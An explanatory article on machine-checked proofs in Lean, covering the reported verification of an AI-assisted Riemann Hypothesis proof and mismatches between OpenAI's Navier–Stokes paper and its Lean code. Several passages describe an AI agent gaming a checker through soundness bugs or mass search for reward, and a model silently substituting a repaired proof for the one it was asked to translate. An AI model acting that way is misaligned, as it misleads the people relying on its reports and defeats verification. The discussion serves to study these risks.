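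In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term (an expression) of that type. "2 + 2 = 4" is a type that has a term, while "2 + 2 = 5" is a type that should have none. Proving a theorem means writing a term of the right type, so checking a proof is the same kind of task as checking that the doubling function hasn't been given a word instead of a number. Logicians call this link between proofs and programs the Curry–Howard correspondence.

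The logical words fit the same scheme. A proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that some number has a property is also a pair, consisting of the number and a proof that it has the property.

Here is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

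theorem sum_even (a b : Nat) : IsEven a → IsEven b → IsEven (a + b) :=
  fun ⟨r, hr⟩ ⟨s, hs⟩ => ⟨r + s, by rw [hr, hs, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines an even number as one that equals 2 × k for some natural number k. The next line states the theorem, and the last line contains the proof. The kernel has to confirm that the proof has the type given by the statement:

1. The statement says that if a is even and b is even, then a + b is even. Its proof must therefore be a function that takes a proof that a is even and a proof that b is even. The word `fun` introduces a function with these two inputs.
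2. By the definition, a proof that a is even is a pair: a number r and a proof, named hr, that a = 2r. A proof that b is even is likewise a number s and a proof, hs, that b = 2s.
3. The function has to return a proof that a + b is even, which is also a pair. It returns r + s as the number, so the other half of the pair must prove that a + b = 2(r + s).
4. That half replaces a with 2r and b with 2s. It then uses a theorem from Lean's library, `Nat.mul_add`, which turns 2(r + s) into 2r + 2s. Both sides of the equation are now the same, and the kernel accepts the proof.

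For 6 and 10, r is 3 and s is 5, so the function returns 8 and a proof that 6 + 10 = 2 × 8. If the author had written r × s instead of r + s, the last part would have had to prove that 6 + 10 = 2 × 15, which no term could do.

The part that begins with `by` calls a tactic, a program that writes a piece of the term for the author. Tactics can be long, complicated and buggy, and an AI system may have picked one by trial and error. None of this affects the kernel's check, because the kernel examines only the finished term.

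The kernel checks long proofs in the same way. After it accepts a theorem, later proofs can use that theorem by name, as the example uses `Nat.mul_add`, and the kernel only needs to look up what the theorem states. Some steps also require calculation, such as confirming that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number. A very simple kernel would calculate too slowly for large proofs, so working kernels include shortcuts, and each shortcut adds code that could be wrong.

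### Axioms, "sorry" and the trusted base

Every formal proof starts from axioms, statements the system accepts without proof. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, rests on three standard axioms that few mathematicians would object to. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* names them as `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second selects an object from any collection known not to be empty. The third lets mathematicians treat different objects as one, as when they count 1/2 and 2/4 as the same fraction.

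An author can also declare new axioms. For example, an author could declare the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, which Lean would accept because the conclusion follows from the assumption. Such an axiom is easy to find, but only if someone runs the Lean command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

The placeholder `sorry` is a more common problem. Authors write it where a proof is missing so that they can work on the rest of a file first. Lean issues a warning but still compiles the file. As noze points out, a single `sorry` in a minor result allows everything built on that result to compile too. The number of AI-written proofs that compile can therefore be much higher than the number that are complete. The list of axioms also reveals these gaps, because Lean records the use of `sorry` as an extra axiom called `sorryAx`.

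About 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October came with some Lean code, according to Xena. The three that have been retracted had none. But in many cases, including this release, nobody had yet systematically run the tests that show what the code proves.

A checker's trusted base is everything that must be correct for its approval to be reliable. For a Lean proof, this includes the kernel, the axioms, the definitions used in the theorem's statement, and the computer that ran the check. It does not include the author, the tactics or the thousands of intermediate results. A dishonest author can still try to exploit a bug in the kernel, misstate the theorem, add an axiom or tamper with the surrounding software, but people can investigate each of these without reading the proof.

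A small kernel makes this practical because a few programmers can study it closely, and everyone who uses it afterwards benefits from their work. Reading 17 million lines at one line per second, without stopping, would take about 200 days, and the reader would learn little from most of them.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes lie below any given number, but the true count is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that the size of this error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. Some of these zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann proposed that all the others are complex numbers with real part 1/2. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed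 this by computer for trillions of zeros by 2021, but there are infinitely many zeros.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website announcing a proof. He had worked on the proof for about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It was a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Alpöge did not publish a version for people to read.

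Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge looked for a substitute in a chain of transformations called theta lifts. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes his account of the decisive step, in which Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. In a footnote quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

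So the author could not vouch for his own proof in the usual way, and he referred doubters to the Lean code.

### What people checked, and how long it took

Within a day, members of the Lean and Mathlib communities had tested the code against four criteria that Xena had published the week before. The correct statement of the theorem had to exist in Lean, the code had to compile, it had to prove that statement, and the proof had to be valid.

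Mathlib already contained the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the zeta function and the Riemann hypothesis to the library. In the formal version, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The number 1 is excluded explicitly because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean must return something for every input. The number theorists who vetted the statement had to know such details, but they had only one sentence to judge.

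Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published the most detailed record of the other checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It lists the results as they stood late on 20 November. The running time for con-leche and the note about lean4lean's limit come from HeadTopics.

| Check | Problem it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Broken or missing code | No errors; finished at 16:43 UTC |
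| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Extra assumptions or uses of `sorry` | Only the three standard axioms |
| Compare the copy of Mathlib with the official one | Altered definitions | All 8,322 compiled Mathlib files identical |
| Run every compiled file through Lean's kernel again | Results that had bypassed the kernel | All accepted by about 18:17 UTC |
| Check the whole proof with nanoda, a separate kernel | A bug in Lean's own kernel | Accepted after 27 minutes 42 seconds |
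| Check the whole proof with con-leche, another separate kernel | A bug in Lean's own kernel | Accepted after about 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Check every compiled file with lean4lean, a further checker | A bug in Lean's own kernel | All accepted, five of them only after a rerun with a higher limit on computation |
| Compare the five theorems with separately written statements | A proof of the wrong theorem | All five match |

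For the comparison in the last row, community members wrote a new file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same as the one in that file.

The proof's source files could also have contained harmful code, because Lean files can run programs while they compile. Volunteers therefore exported the proof as plain data, which cannot run anything, and gave that to the checkers. The export took up 61.6 gigabytes, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the library on their own machines and produced the same export. They could do this because a Lean project records the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib it needs. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists setting this up among the first steps for people with a claimed proof. Michael Rubinstein,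 a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also repeated the checks and found no errors, Techno-Science reports.

On 21 November, about 21 hours after Sutherland's compilation finished, the Lean and Mathlib communities said in a joint statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement, as did the Lean Focused Research Organisation (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean.

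The public records differ on whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the exported proof. The joint statement lists it among the programs that had. But Sutherland's own run of that check was still going a day later, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Someone else may have finished it first. The discrepancy is minor because Lean's kernel had already accepted every compiled file and other checkers had accepted the export.

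### What the certificate covers

The joint statement certifies the classical Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns a single function. Alpöge also claimed the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which is the same statement about a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these functions to study primes in regular sequences, such as the numbers ending in 7. Four of the library's five main theorems concern this family, and Sutherland's checks cover all five.

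So there is strong evidence for the generalised result too, but the communities left it out of their formal endorsement. The name can also mislead, because some mathematicians use "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for much wider classes of functions, which these theorems do not cover. Alpöge wrote that he expected the method to yield a further extension, the Extended Riemann Hypothesis, but did not claim to have proved it.

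No one yet fully understands the proof, and as of December no journal had published a complete account for human readers. Many news reports repeated that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but that figure is unreliable because Alpöge later apologised for a joke about it. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told reporters he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

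Rubinstein has released a draft guide explaining the mathematics, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The programmer lsernau has posted *grh-lean*, which the project's description calls a short Lean proof of the generalised hypothesis. Alpöge had predicted that others would soon greatly simplify his argument. A short proof would be easier for people to learn from and would give them a second proof to check.

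The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, applies a different standard from the Lean community. It requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. In December its president, Martin Bridson, said the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, and that its rules dated from "a pre-AI era". The institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that the institute has since moved it to a list of "active" problems. However, the page names the wrong mathematician as the proof's author, so its report needs confirmation.

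Bridson can be cautious without doubting the Lean check, because the prize rules concern whether mathematicians have absorbed and accepted a result, which takes time even when the proof is correct. Someone who only needs to know whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true, perhaps because another theorem depends on it, learns much more from the Lean check than from the institute's list.

### When the checker is wrong

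A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. A single such bug can make every statement provable. If a checker accepts a proof that 0 = 1, this contradicts the theorem that 0 and 1 are different, and in Lean's logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Someone could then derive the Riemann Hypothesis, or its negation, in a few more lines.

This also means that the plausibility of the Riemann Hypothesis does not show that the proof is valid. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and trillions of confirmed zeros supported it, but a faulty checker can accept an invalid proof whether or not the statement is true.

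Kernels have had soundness bugs. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported that people had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq. They considered Rocq's underlying logic reliable and attributed the bugs to the program that implements it. An efficient kernel relies on many unwritten assumptions about its own code, and a programmer who changes one part can break an assumption made in another.

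Lean had a better record until 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found very few bugs of this kind for many years. Then AI models became very good at finding them, and during the summer there was a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel, in the separate checkers for Lean and in other proof assistants. In August, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published a review of one soundness bug.

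People also began to worry that an AI agent told to prove a hard theorem might find it easier to exploit such a bug in the checker than to do the mathematics. Breitner writes that he has not seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to, and he dismisses some apparent cases as publicity stunts. But a more capable system might behave differently, particularly if its training rewarded it for every proof that a checker accepted.

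Lean's developers repaired their kernel and encouraged more people to write checkers. A public test site now compares 36 of them. The developers also simplified parts of Lean's logic to make a correct checker easier to write. Breitner created con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent formal system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so even the proof about con-leche has to assume, from outside Lean's logic, that set theory is consistent. Few mathematicians worry about that assumption. A more practical concern is a bug in the program that checked the proof, or in the ordinary compilers and computers that people use to run con-leche. Still, con-leche is now much less likely to have a bug in its reasoning about proofs than a checker that people have only tested.

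### Are several checkers better than one?

Hindustan Times notes that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* argues that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. A bad proof passes only if every checker accepts each of its bad steps, so a flaw in one checker isn't enough. Unrelated flaws in two checkers aren't enough either, because each checker will reject the step that the other wrongly accepts.

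A second proof checker helps less if it shares errors with the first, as is also true of human and AI reviewers. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one false proof in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will accept only one false proof in a million. If half of the first checker's errors come from a flaw that the second shares, both will accept at least one in 2,000, which is at least 500 times as many.

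Programs written separately tend to share weaknesses. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable on their own, but at least two failed together on 1,255 of the cases, and as many as eight failed together on a few. Shared failures were far more common than they would have been if the errors were independent. Some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, so different programmers make mistakes in the same places.

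Lean's checkers could share errors for similar reasons. Their developers work from the same description of Lean's logic, read one another's code and use many of the same shortcuts, which the checkers need to run quickly. Several of the checks on Alpöge's proof also used the same exported file.

A search for a proof that passes creates another problem. The figure of one in a million describes a false proof picked without regard to the checkers. Suppose instead that an AI system produces a million different false proofs, tries each one on both checkers and publishes any that passes. Even if the checkers' errors are fully independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

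1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

With three million attempts, the probability is about 0.95. The people who receive the proof see only the one that passed. A capable system could also study how the checkers work instead of guessing at random. The checkers' failure rates then matter less than whether there is any false proof that they all accept, and how hard it is to find. An extra checker adds almost nothing unless it rejects false proofs that all the others would accept.

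Claude's part in the Riemann case makes it harder to judge how independent the checks were. Claude helped find the proof, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Huxiu reports that Claude also wrote con-leche's kernel. If one model writes a proof, a checker and the commands that run the checker, it could miss the same kind of error in all three.

There are good reasons to think this did not happen. Breitner built con-leche before anyone outside Alpöge's circle had seen the proof, and its guarantee rests on a formal proof rather than Claude's reliability. Other people wrote nanoda and lean4lean. Lean4lean checked the compiled files instead of the export, so an error in the export would not have affected its result. Dozens of volunteers compiled the library without relying on Sutherland's machine. An undetected error would have to escape all of these checks,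 and nobody has suggested what it might be.

A second proof by a different route would provide evidence that adding more checkers cannot. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford drew attention to a draft of more than 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. If it is correct, it will support the conclusion without depending on Lean. But thezvi writes that, by Masullo's own account, the manuscript still has a number of problems and is far from ready.

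The exported proof can also be rechecked. If someone finds a new bug in nanoda, they can fix it and then rerun the same file, which takes about half an hour. By contrast, once Hales's referees were exhausted, a new panel would have had to start again from the first page.

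## Does a machine-checked proof show that the written argument is correct?

AI companies often announce a theorem by publishing a paper for people to read and Lean code for a computer to check. Someone who wants to rely on both has three claims to consider:

1. Lean has accepted a proof of the formal statement.
2. The formal statement is the theorem that the paper announces.
3. The argument in the paper is correct.

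A successful check shows that the formal statement has a proof, barring rare bugs in the proof checker's kernel. People still have to confirm that this statement is the intended one, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out. Even if it is, the paper's argument may be wrong, because a theorem can have many proofs and Lean may have checked a different one.

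### How an AI system translates a proof

In autoformalisation, an AI system translates ordinary mathematical or technical prose into a formal language such as Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, distinguish two tasks that go by this name. In the easier one, people already have a correct Lean statement of the theorem and want a Lean proof of it, with the written proof as a guide. In the harder one, the system must translate every definition, statement and proof in a text without changing what any of them means.

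An AI system can do the easier task by drafting a Lean proof, running Lean, and revising the draft until Lean accepts it without `sorry` or extra axioms. No step compares the draft with the written proof. If the written proof is invalid, a faithful translation will never compile, so the system can finish only by departing from the text.

Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof, factorising the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claiming that neither factor is negative when x ≥ −1. At x = 0 the polynomial is 1, but that product is −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), a square times a factor that is never negative when x ≥ −1. A user gave the wrong proof to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model found the right factorisation and returned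 a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original argument was correct.

Someone who only needs the theorem may welcome such a repair, but a student who wants to know whether their own proof is right will not. *LeanSide* (2026), which tests a system that checks students' proofs in Lean, therefore scores the accuracy of the system's verdict separately from whether its translation preserves what the student wrote. Experts judged 117 of the more than 1,100 student steps to be wrong, and the system would have passed them all if its translation had silently repaired them.

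### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had proved that a smooth flow can break down, its speed growing without bound in finite time. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean formalisation, which GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write and verify.

The result is about a fluid with an outside force acting on it. The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a proof of any one of four alternatives as a solution. A and B say that a smooth solution always exists for all time when there is no outside force, in infinite space (A) or in space that repeats periodically (B). C and D say that for some smooth starting conditions and some smooth outside force, no such solution exists in infinite space (C) or in periodic space (D). OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*,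 the description of its Lean code, claims C and D for every positive viscosity. In OpenAI's example, the fluid starts at rest and the force sets it moving. The proof does not settle whether a viscous fluid can break down without an outside force. OpenAI also announced a breakdown without an outside force, but for the Euler equations, which describe fluids with no viscosity.

Bastounis and colleagues compared the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and describe two mismatches in detail. One is in an estimate that the paper uses to reverse a derivative. Let N stand for differentiation in a fixed direction and N⁻¹ for the reverse operation. Let ‖F‖ᵣ be the largest size that a function F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two versions are:

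- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The constants C and K do not depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of F.

The extra derivative comes from a slightly different calculation. Both proofs break F into waves, each with a frequency k. Reversing the derivative can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by about |k|ᵐ. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, each wave starts no larger than about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so it ends up no larger than about 1/|k|³. With m + 5 derivatives, the final bound is about 1/|k|⁴. Because F depends on two variables, the sum over all the waves is finite whenever the power is greater than 2, so both calculations work. The mismatch is no reason to think the paper's estimate is false, but a mathematician who uses that estimate in later work cannot cite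 the Lean code as a check of it.

The other mismatch concerns the pressure of the fluid within a large region. The paper bounds the pressure's effect using only a measure of the fluid's velocity, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply the velocity changes from place to place. The paper relies on a published theorem about Riesz transforms, operations that help recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof instead uses an inequality that bounds a function by its derivatives, which introduces the extra dependence. Bastounis and colleagues say that the two bounds are hard to compare, so Lean has checked neither the paper's bound nor its argument for it.

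They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked one of them, and referees still need to check the one in the paper.

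People who formalise proofs by hand also change the argument as they go. For the Flyspeck project, Hales first wrote a new book-length version of his Kepler proof as a guide for the formal work, so readers had a text meant to match the code. OpenAI presented its Lean code as a formalisation of the results in its paper, and a reader could easily assume that the code also formalises the paper's reasoning.

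### Can a program always translate faithfully?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. In their example, a textbook takes a polynomial p and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement makes sense only if n exists. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, then n does not exist, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always solve the equation. A Lean translation can compile anyway, because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. The code then proves the identity for r = 1, even though r is undefined in the textbook.

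A perfect translator would refuse to translate this remark, so it would have to work out whether n exists. This is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop and which no algorithm can solve for every program. A device that answered every halting question could determine whether the equation has a solution for any single value of n, because a program that searches for a solution stops exactly when it finds one. But the translator might have to repeat this for infinitely many values of n. Bastounis and colleagues prove that when k is 9 or more, no algorithm can decide every case, even with such a device. More elaborate definitions make the problem harder without limit.

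This is a worst-case result, and it implies little about ordinary texts. Programmers regularly prove that particular programs stop, although no method works for all programs. Textbook authors normally show that a number exists before they name it. The theorem also assumes that the translator must always either produce a faithful translation or declare that none is possible, so it does not cover a translator that may answer "I don't know" or write "assuming that n exists" into the Lean statement. Finding out whether n exists is more a mathematical problem than a translation problem, since a person can translate "the king of France is bald" into German without knowing whether France has a king.

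### How often translations go wrong

The default values in that example cause errors in practice. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without their proofs. One statement says that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean version is false, although it compiled.

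Zhang and colleagues accepted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10. For the two newest models in the table, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

| System | Compiled | Compiled and accepted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with feedback from Lean | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with feedback, search and a drafting tool | 87.2% | 57.7% |
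| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Feedback from Lean raised the number of GPT-5.2's translations that compiled from 54 to 203, but the number that compiled and were not accepted also rose, from 9 to 76. Human reviewers examined all 67 rejected translations from the version with every tool, and a majority of reviewers confirmed 54 as real errors. So at least 23.8% of that system's attempts compiled but had the wrong meaning.

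The newest models seem to do much better than their 83% suggests. In a further review, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol classed only 4 of these models' 54 rejected translations as errors and attributed the rest to mistakes by the judge or faulty textbook statements. This evidence is weaker, because Opus was partly reviewing its own work and both reviewers may have seen the textbooks in training. Nobody checked the translations the judge accepted, so the true error rate is unknown.

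A judge's rejections also become less reliable as translators improve. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 1% are unfaithful, the figure falls to 8%.

Translating a whole book is harder than translating single statements, because an error in one definition affects everything that uses it. In spring 2026 Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 verified Lean declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the translations. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy wrote that he could not find a single accurate one. Brian Nugent wrote that in algebraic geometry the system had proved only what Mathlib already contained. These are individual users' reports on particular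 books, so they do not give an error rate for the library. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mostly with other AI systems, but those checks missed the errors these readers found.

### Ways to catch a mistranslation

In back-translation, an AI system translates the Lean code into ordinary prose, and someone compares the result with the original. This lets people who don't know Lean take part. But Bastounis and colleagues point out that this translation also needs to be checked. The AI system would probably translate the faulty matrix statement as "closed under products and inverses", which is almost exactly the textbook's wording, so the reader wouldn't learn about the inverse of 0.

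AI judges compare the text and the code directly. Zhang and colleagues tested their pair of judges on 59 statements that a different system had translated. The judges agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 54 of them. The judges accepted 46 of the translations, two of which the reviewers thought were unfaithful. Any two reviewers agreed with each other on between 76% and 91% of the cases.

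An equivalence test compares a new Lean statement with a trusted one by trying to prove each from the other. *ProofBridge* (2025) used this test, with Gemini 2.5 Pro looking for the proofs. But any two proved theorems imply each other, even unrelated ones. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational". A prover asked to derive one from the other can ignore the premise and prove the conclusion from Mathlib. The test therefore becomes less reliable as provers improve.

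An established test called BEq+ limits the methods a prover may use, but it accepted 54 of 100 non-equivalent pairs that Li and colleagues had assembled to expose this weakness. Their own test accepted none of them. It allows only steps that rephrase or weaken a statement, and checks whether the finished proof depends on the premise. *AIProver* (2026) uses a simpler rule and discards a match if software can prove either statement without the other.

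Stricter tests also reject good translations. On a standard test set, Li and colleagues' test accepted no non-equivalent pairs but recognised only 65.6% of the equivalent ones. *ITPEval* (2026) notes that two statements can fail a test and still be equivalent, because the search may not find a proof. An equivalence test also needs a trusted Lean statement to compare against, and if that statement contains a mistake, a translation with the same mistake will pass.

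Another approach is to check known consequences. A correct definition of "prime", for example, should make 7 prime and 1 not prime. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, had a language model propose statements that should or should not follow from a theorem, and used Lean to test them. They report catching 89.6% of the unfaithful statements in their benchmark, with false alarms on 3.0% of the faithful ones. An AI judge caught 63.3%. This is a short workshop paper. The method targets the same four kinds of error that the benchmark contains, so it may do less well elsewhere, but they report that these four kinds made up 94% of the errors in a sample of 400 real translations.

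All these methods work on single statements, but a long proof contains thousands. AI systems can help find suspicious places. GPT-6 Astra found the mismatch between m + 4 and m + 5 derivatives in less than four minutes, although the prompt named the lemma and suggested that something was wrong with it. Bastounis and colleagues still had to compare the paper with the code themselves, a task they call delicate and very time-consuming.

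### Results without a complete formal proof

By the Xena post's figures, roughly 400 of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October have no Lean proof, including the three since retracted. For these papers, the written argument is the only evidence. A retraction rate of three in 400 is low, but it reflects only the errors that somebody has found, and few people have had time to read the papers closely.

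Lean might not have prevented those retractions. If the sign error made a theorem false, Lean would have rejected any proof of a correct translation of that theorem. But if the theorem was true and the error only invalidated its written proof, an AI system might have fixed the error in the Lean proof, as in the cubic example, and left it in the paper.

Outsiders can check even less of OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Solving the Clay problem requires proving that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its particles have a smallest possible mass above zero. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee says it wants to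 be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

Withholding a doubtful proof spares other mathematicians some work, but it leaves five people to read 1,147 pages. The text of the Kepler proof was much shorter, yet it and its computer code exhausted twelve referees. Until the committee publishes the proof, other people have only OpenAI's announcement to judge it by.

### Who can check what a statement means?

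A Lean version would help the committee only if somebody first wrote down in Lean what it means for Yang–Mills theory to exist. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* describes a public collection of such statements. The collection's maintainers now mark the Yang–Mills statement as incomplete, because a two-dimensional toy model would satisfy its existence claim. Because of an error in the definitions, the statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, concerned geometric objects with no points, which made it trivially true. An error in the statement of P versus NP put every problem into NP, the class of problems whose answers are quick to check.

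These statements are short compared with a proof, yet the mistakes lasted for months. In March 2025, Morrison (2025) pointed out problems with the collection's Navier–Stokes statement. In January 2026, during a discussion of a claimed solution that relied on the collection (Vergo and Skrivan, 2026), Skrivan asked whether experts had checked the statement and said he thought it was wrong. For a time the collection also offered "one of the four alternatives is true" as a target, which requires no fluid dynamics to prove. The maintainers removed that version in June 2026, but it returned in July and they removed it again in September.

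A statement takes more expertise to check when it depends on many definitions that few people have used. The formal Riemann Hypothesis is one sentence about a function that Mathlib users already knew well. A faithful formal statement of the Hodge conjecture would need several definitions that Mathlib does not yet contain. Navier–Stokes falls between them because its ingredients are standard but awkward to state exactly. The equations involve a rate of change over time, which is hard to define at the first instant because there is no earlier time. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* uses a one-sided rate of change at that instant, while Reservoir requires the equations to hold only after it. The two versions should agree for smooth solutions, but a reader needs some calculus to see why and some knowledge of Lean to notice the difference.

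For a famous problem, experts need to do this work only once. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, proposed that the Lean community publish "challenge files" containing trusted statements of open problems. Software can then compare a proof with the file, as it did for the Riemann Hypothesis, and someone who knows neither the subject nor Lean can rely on the result. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) wrote that a wrongly coded statement is a more likely cause of failure than a bug in Lean, and that people have "presumably" checked the Navier–Stokes statement by now. A published challenge file with named reviewers would show who had checked it.

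An ordinary lemma in a new paper has no such file. In the discussion that Rute started, the mathematician Timothy Chow said that an average referee would find it very hard to check that a Lean theorem matches the one in a preprint, even if the author is honest and helpful. Elliot Glazer thought such a referee should probably consult a Lean expert. The derivative estimate in the Navier–Stokes paper is a lemma of this kind. OpenAI published it with Lean code four weeks before Bastounis and colleagues reported that the code did not match the estimate.

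## Can scientific arguments be checked once their assumptions are written down?

A scientific conclusion usually rests on measurements, laws and approximations as well as the kind of axioms used in pure mathematics. A scientist can still use a proof assistant by writing each of these into a theorem as an assumption. The theorem then has the form "if A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ hold, then C holds". Lean checks that C follows from the assumptions, and people who know the subject decide whether the assumptions are true. For the road bridge, Lean could check that the joints will last fifty years if the steel is as strong as the report states and the traffic stays below a stated load. This applies the logician's reply to Toulmin, that an arguer can write a warrant down as a premise.

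### A derivation from chemistry

Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover*, applied this approach to Irving Langmuir's theory of how gas molecules stick to a surface. Molecules land on empty sites at a rate k₁pS, where p is the gas pressure and S is the concentration of empty sites. They leave at a rate k₂A, where A is the concentration of occupied sites. At equilibrium the two rates are equal. If S₀ = S + A is the total concentration of sites and K = k₁/k₂, a few lines of algebra give the fraction of sites that are occupied:

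A/S₀ = Kp/(1 + Kp)

In the Lean version, the two rates, the equilibrium and the number of sites are explicit assumptions. Bobbin and colleagues also had to add three conditions that the usual derivation leaves out. Each requires some quantity to be nonzero, because Lean will not cancel a term that might be zero.

One equation in the manuscript that Bobbin and colleagues submitted had S where it should have had S₀. Neither they nor the peer reviewers noticed, and a reader of the preprint eventually pointed it out. Bobbin and colleagues note that Lean catches such slips immediately.

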